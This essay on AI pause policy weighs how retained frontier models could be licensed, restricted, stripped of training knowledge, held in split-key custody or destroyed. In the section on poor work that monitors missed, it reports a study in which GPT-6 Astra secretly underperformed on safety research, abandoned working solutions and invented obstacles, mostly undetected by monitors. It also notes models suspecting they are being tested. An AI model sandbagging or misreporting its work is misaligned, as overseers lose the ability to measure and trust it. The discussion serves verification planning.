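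A pause agreement could create a programme that licenses the use of retained models for AI safety research. The licensing body would check each applicant, approve the project and audit the model's logs. It would have to judge work that could advance both safety and capabilities, since a better method for training a model to be honest might also help train it to write code. Approved researchers could also pass useful code to people outside the programme, where it would be very hard to trace.

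Independent researchers would bear much of the burden. Anthropic's restrictions, for example, kept Kirgis and colleagues from testing its strongest models. Studies like theirs are some of the best public evidence on how much a retained model could help with a restart, so such restrictions would make a pause harder to plan.

Limits on public access also do not cover the people with the most training expertise, who work at the laboratories. During a pause, a laboratory that kept an unrestricted model and a small experienced team would be much better prepared to restart training than any of its customers.

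Anthropic has begun a small experiment in restricting its own use of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work to make models more able. Its researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so during each wait they lose only the benefit of the newer one. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, then Fable 5.1, then Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, an average of about 76 days per new version. At that pace, researchers would be without the newest model for capabilities research about 18% of the time.

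The wait itself would be pointless in a long pause, because there would be no new frontier models to wait for. The experiment is useful because it requires Anthropic to separate capabilities research from everything else its staff do with a model. If the company can do this reliably and show outsiders its records, a pause agreement could require the same separation for years. If staff can avoid the rule by describing a capabilities project as safety research or routine engineering, inspectors enforcing a pause would face the same problem.

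### Poor work that monitors missed

A model can also do worse on one kind of research without being told to. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles while doing safety research. The company then gave the model matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

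OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Some tasks involved things like teaching a model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse these openly. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

An ordinary user would have little chance of noticing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 16% with a standard statistical test, an evaluator would need about

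7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / (0.16 − 0.10)^2 = 490

independent items under each description. Here 7.84 is the usual constant for a test that also has a 5% false-alarm rate. Few teams would do the same work twice under different descriptions, let alone hundreds of times.

This suggests that a company could make a retained model worse at frontier training without its users noticing, as Anthropic originally planned to do with Fable 5. It also makes restrictions harder to verify. An inspector who saw a model fail at AI research might conclude that it lacked the ability, when it would do much better if the task were described differently.

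Newer models could make such tests less reliable. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quotes the company's warning that both 5.2 models suspect more often than its other recent models that they are being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will act in real use. Inspectors could check test results against records of real work, or have an older model without the problem repeat the tasks.

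GPT-6 Astra did better when OpenAI described the task as capabilities research. This gap was also in the wrong direction for a pause, because most supporters of a pause want safety research to continue.

### Removing what a model knows

Developers can leave a subject out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons before training models with 6.9 billion weights. The models stayed weak on the subject even after substantial further training on it, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. They could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt.

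Filtering training data would not change a model that already exists. Its developer would have to pretrain a new one, which for a frontier model would break the training cap. A pause agreement could call for companies to prepare filtered models before it takes effect, but they would have to start months ahead and would probably lose some sales.

Knowledge of AI training is harder to separate from other subjects in a model's training data than knowledge of biological weapons. A developer could remove papers about training language models, Hugging Face's playbook and the Megatron-LM code, but the model would still learn linear algebra, networking and chip programming from other sources. These subjects cover much of what it needs to understand a training pipeline. If the developer removed them too, the model would be a poor programmer.

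Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model do badly on one subject while preserving its other abilities. It takes far less computation than pretraining, so it would probably fit under the draft treaty's limit for existing models. But it often hides knowledge without fully erasing it, and people who hold a model's weights can undo such restrictions. Unlearning is therefore better suited to models that a company hosts, where it can supplement a filter.

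Neither method prevents an agent from looking up what was removed. Public code and experiments could help a model that had lost its knowledge of distributed training, just as manuals and testing helped GPT-5.2 program Huawei's unfamiliar chips. A violator would still need some time and chips to make up for the loss, and removal would be most effective for knowledge that appears in no surviving document.

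An inspector should therefore not only ask the model questions about training but also give it the manuals, the public code and a few chips, and measure how long it takes to build a working pipeline. Comparing that time with the original model's would show how much delay the removal had added.

### Keeping weights in supervised custody

Another option is to put the weights where no single company or government can use them. An international agency could seal them in storage until the parties agreed to a restart. Or it could run the models at a monitored site for approved work, such as medical research or tests of AI safety methods. Sealed storage is simpler to inspect, but it would deprive people of the models' everyday benefits.

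The agency could encrypt the weights and divide the key between several governments. For example, it could make five shares, any three of which would unlock the file. One government could not open it alone or block a restart by refusing to cooperate. If each government had an independent 10% chance of losing its share over ten years, the chance of losing at least three shares would be

10 × 0.1^3 × 0.9^2 + 5 × 0.1^4 × 0.9 + 0.1^5 = 0.9%

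The larger risk is political, because any three of the five could agree to restart without the others. Requiring all five shares would prevent that but raise the chance of losing the key by accident to 41%.

Inspectors could confirm that a company had handed over the right model. Before the pause, they would ask the company's publicly available model some questions and save the answers. They could then ask the deposited copy the same questions, with the same settings, and compare the answers. A match would not prove that the company had no other copy, since a trillion weights fit on an ordinary hard drive.

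Somebody might also have stolen the weights before the agency received them. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A thief could use the model for AI research too. The agency would need stronger security than Anthropic had in June 2026, particularly since a site holding several companies' models would be a more attractive target than any one company.

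The deposit should also include earlier checkpoints and any models customised for the laboratory's own staff, because a laboratory that handed over only its public model could keep the version most useful for a restart.

### Destroying the strongest models

A September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran nuclear agreement would go further and destroy some model weights. It calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years for fully autonomous AI self-improvement and the ability to carry out attacks with biological weapons. Because existing models speed up the development of the next ones, the proposal would set the limit well below those capabilities. It suggests destroying at least GPT-6, Fable 5.1 and the Mythos version of Fable 5.1.

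The margin is deliberately large because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The author would rather aim for a breakout time of three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. An actual breakout time of at least a year would give slow institutions a chance to respond.

The author estimates that self-improving AI is one to two years away at the current pace, and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If destruction left a violator with only an open-weight model to start from, those figures would add up to a breakout time of 18 to 32 months. Only the upper part of that range meets a two-year target.

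A violator would probably make slower progress than the whole industry does now, since it would have fewer chips and people. The proposal would limit chips partly for this reason. In one of its examples, a pause that kept a stronger model might have the same breakout time as one that kept a weaker model but allowed each party twice as many chips. Limits on chips are easier to verify than limits on models, because inspectors can count chips and nobody can copy them.

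Under the proposal, the limit could also change during a pause. If somebody leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order the best remaining model destroyed. If somebody released a stronger open-weight model, the authority would lower the number of chips each party could hold, because it could not recall the downloaded copies.

Destroying the models has drawbacks even when it works. Safety researchers would lose the models they most need to study, including any whose faults they had only begun to understand. If development lawfully resumed, developers would be without their most capable assistant and a valuable starting point for training. Companies would also resist destroying products that were expensive to build, and some might hide a copy in case their rivals did the same.

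The choice of models would also need frequent revision. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after the proposal named Fable 5.1, so an agreement that listed models by name could be out of date before anyone signed it. A rule based on measured ability would last longer, but it would depend on tests that models such as GPT-6 Astra can fail even when they have the ability.

An agreement could put the strongest models in custody first and destroy them only if a leak or a new training method shortened the breakout time too much. Governments would have to agree in advance on who could order their destruction, because a country that expected to benefit from a restart would have a strong incentive to delay it.
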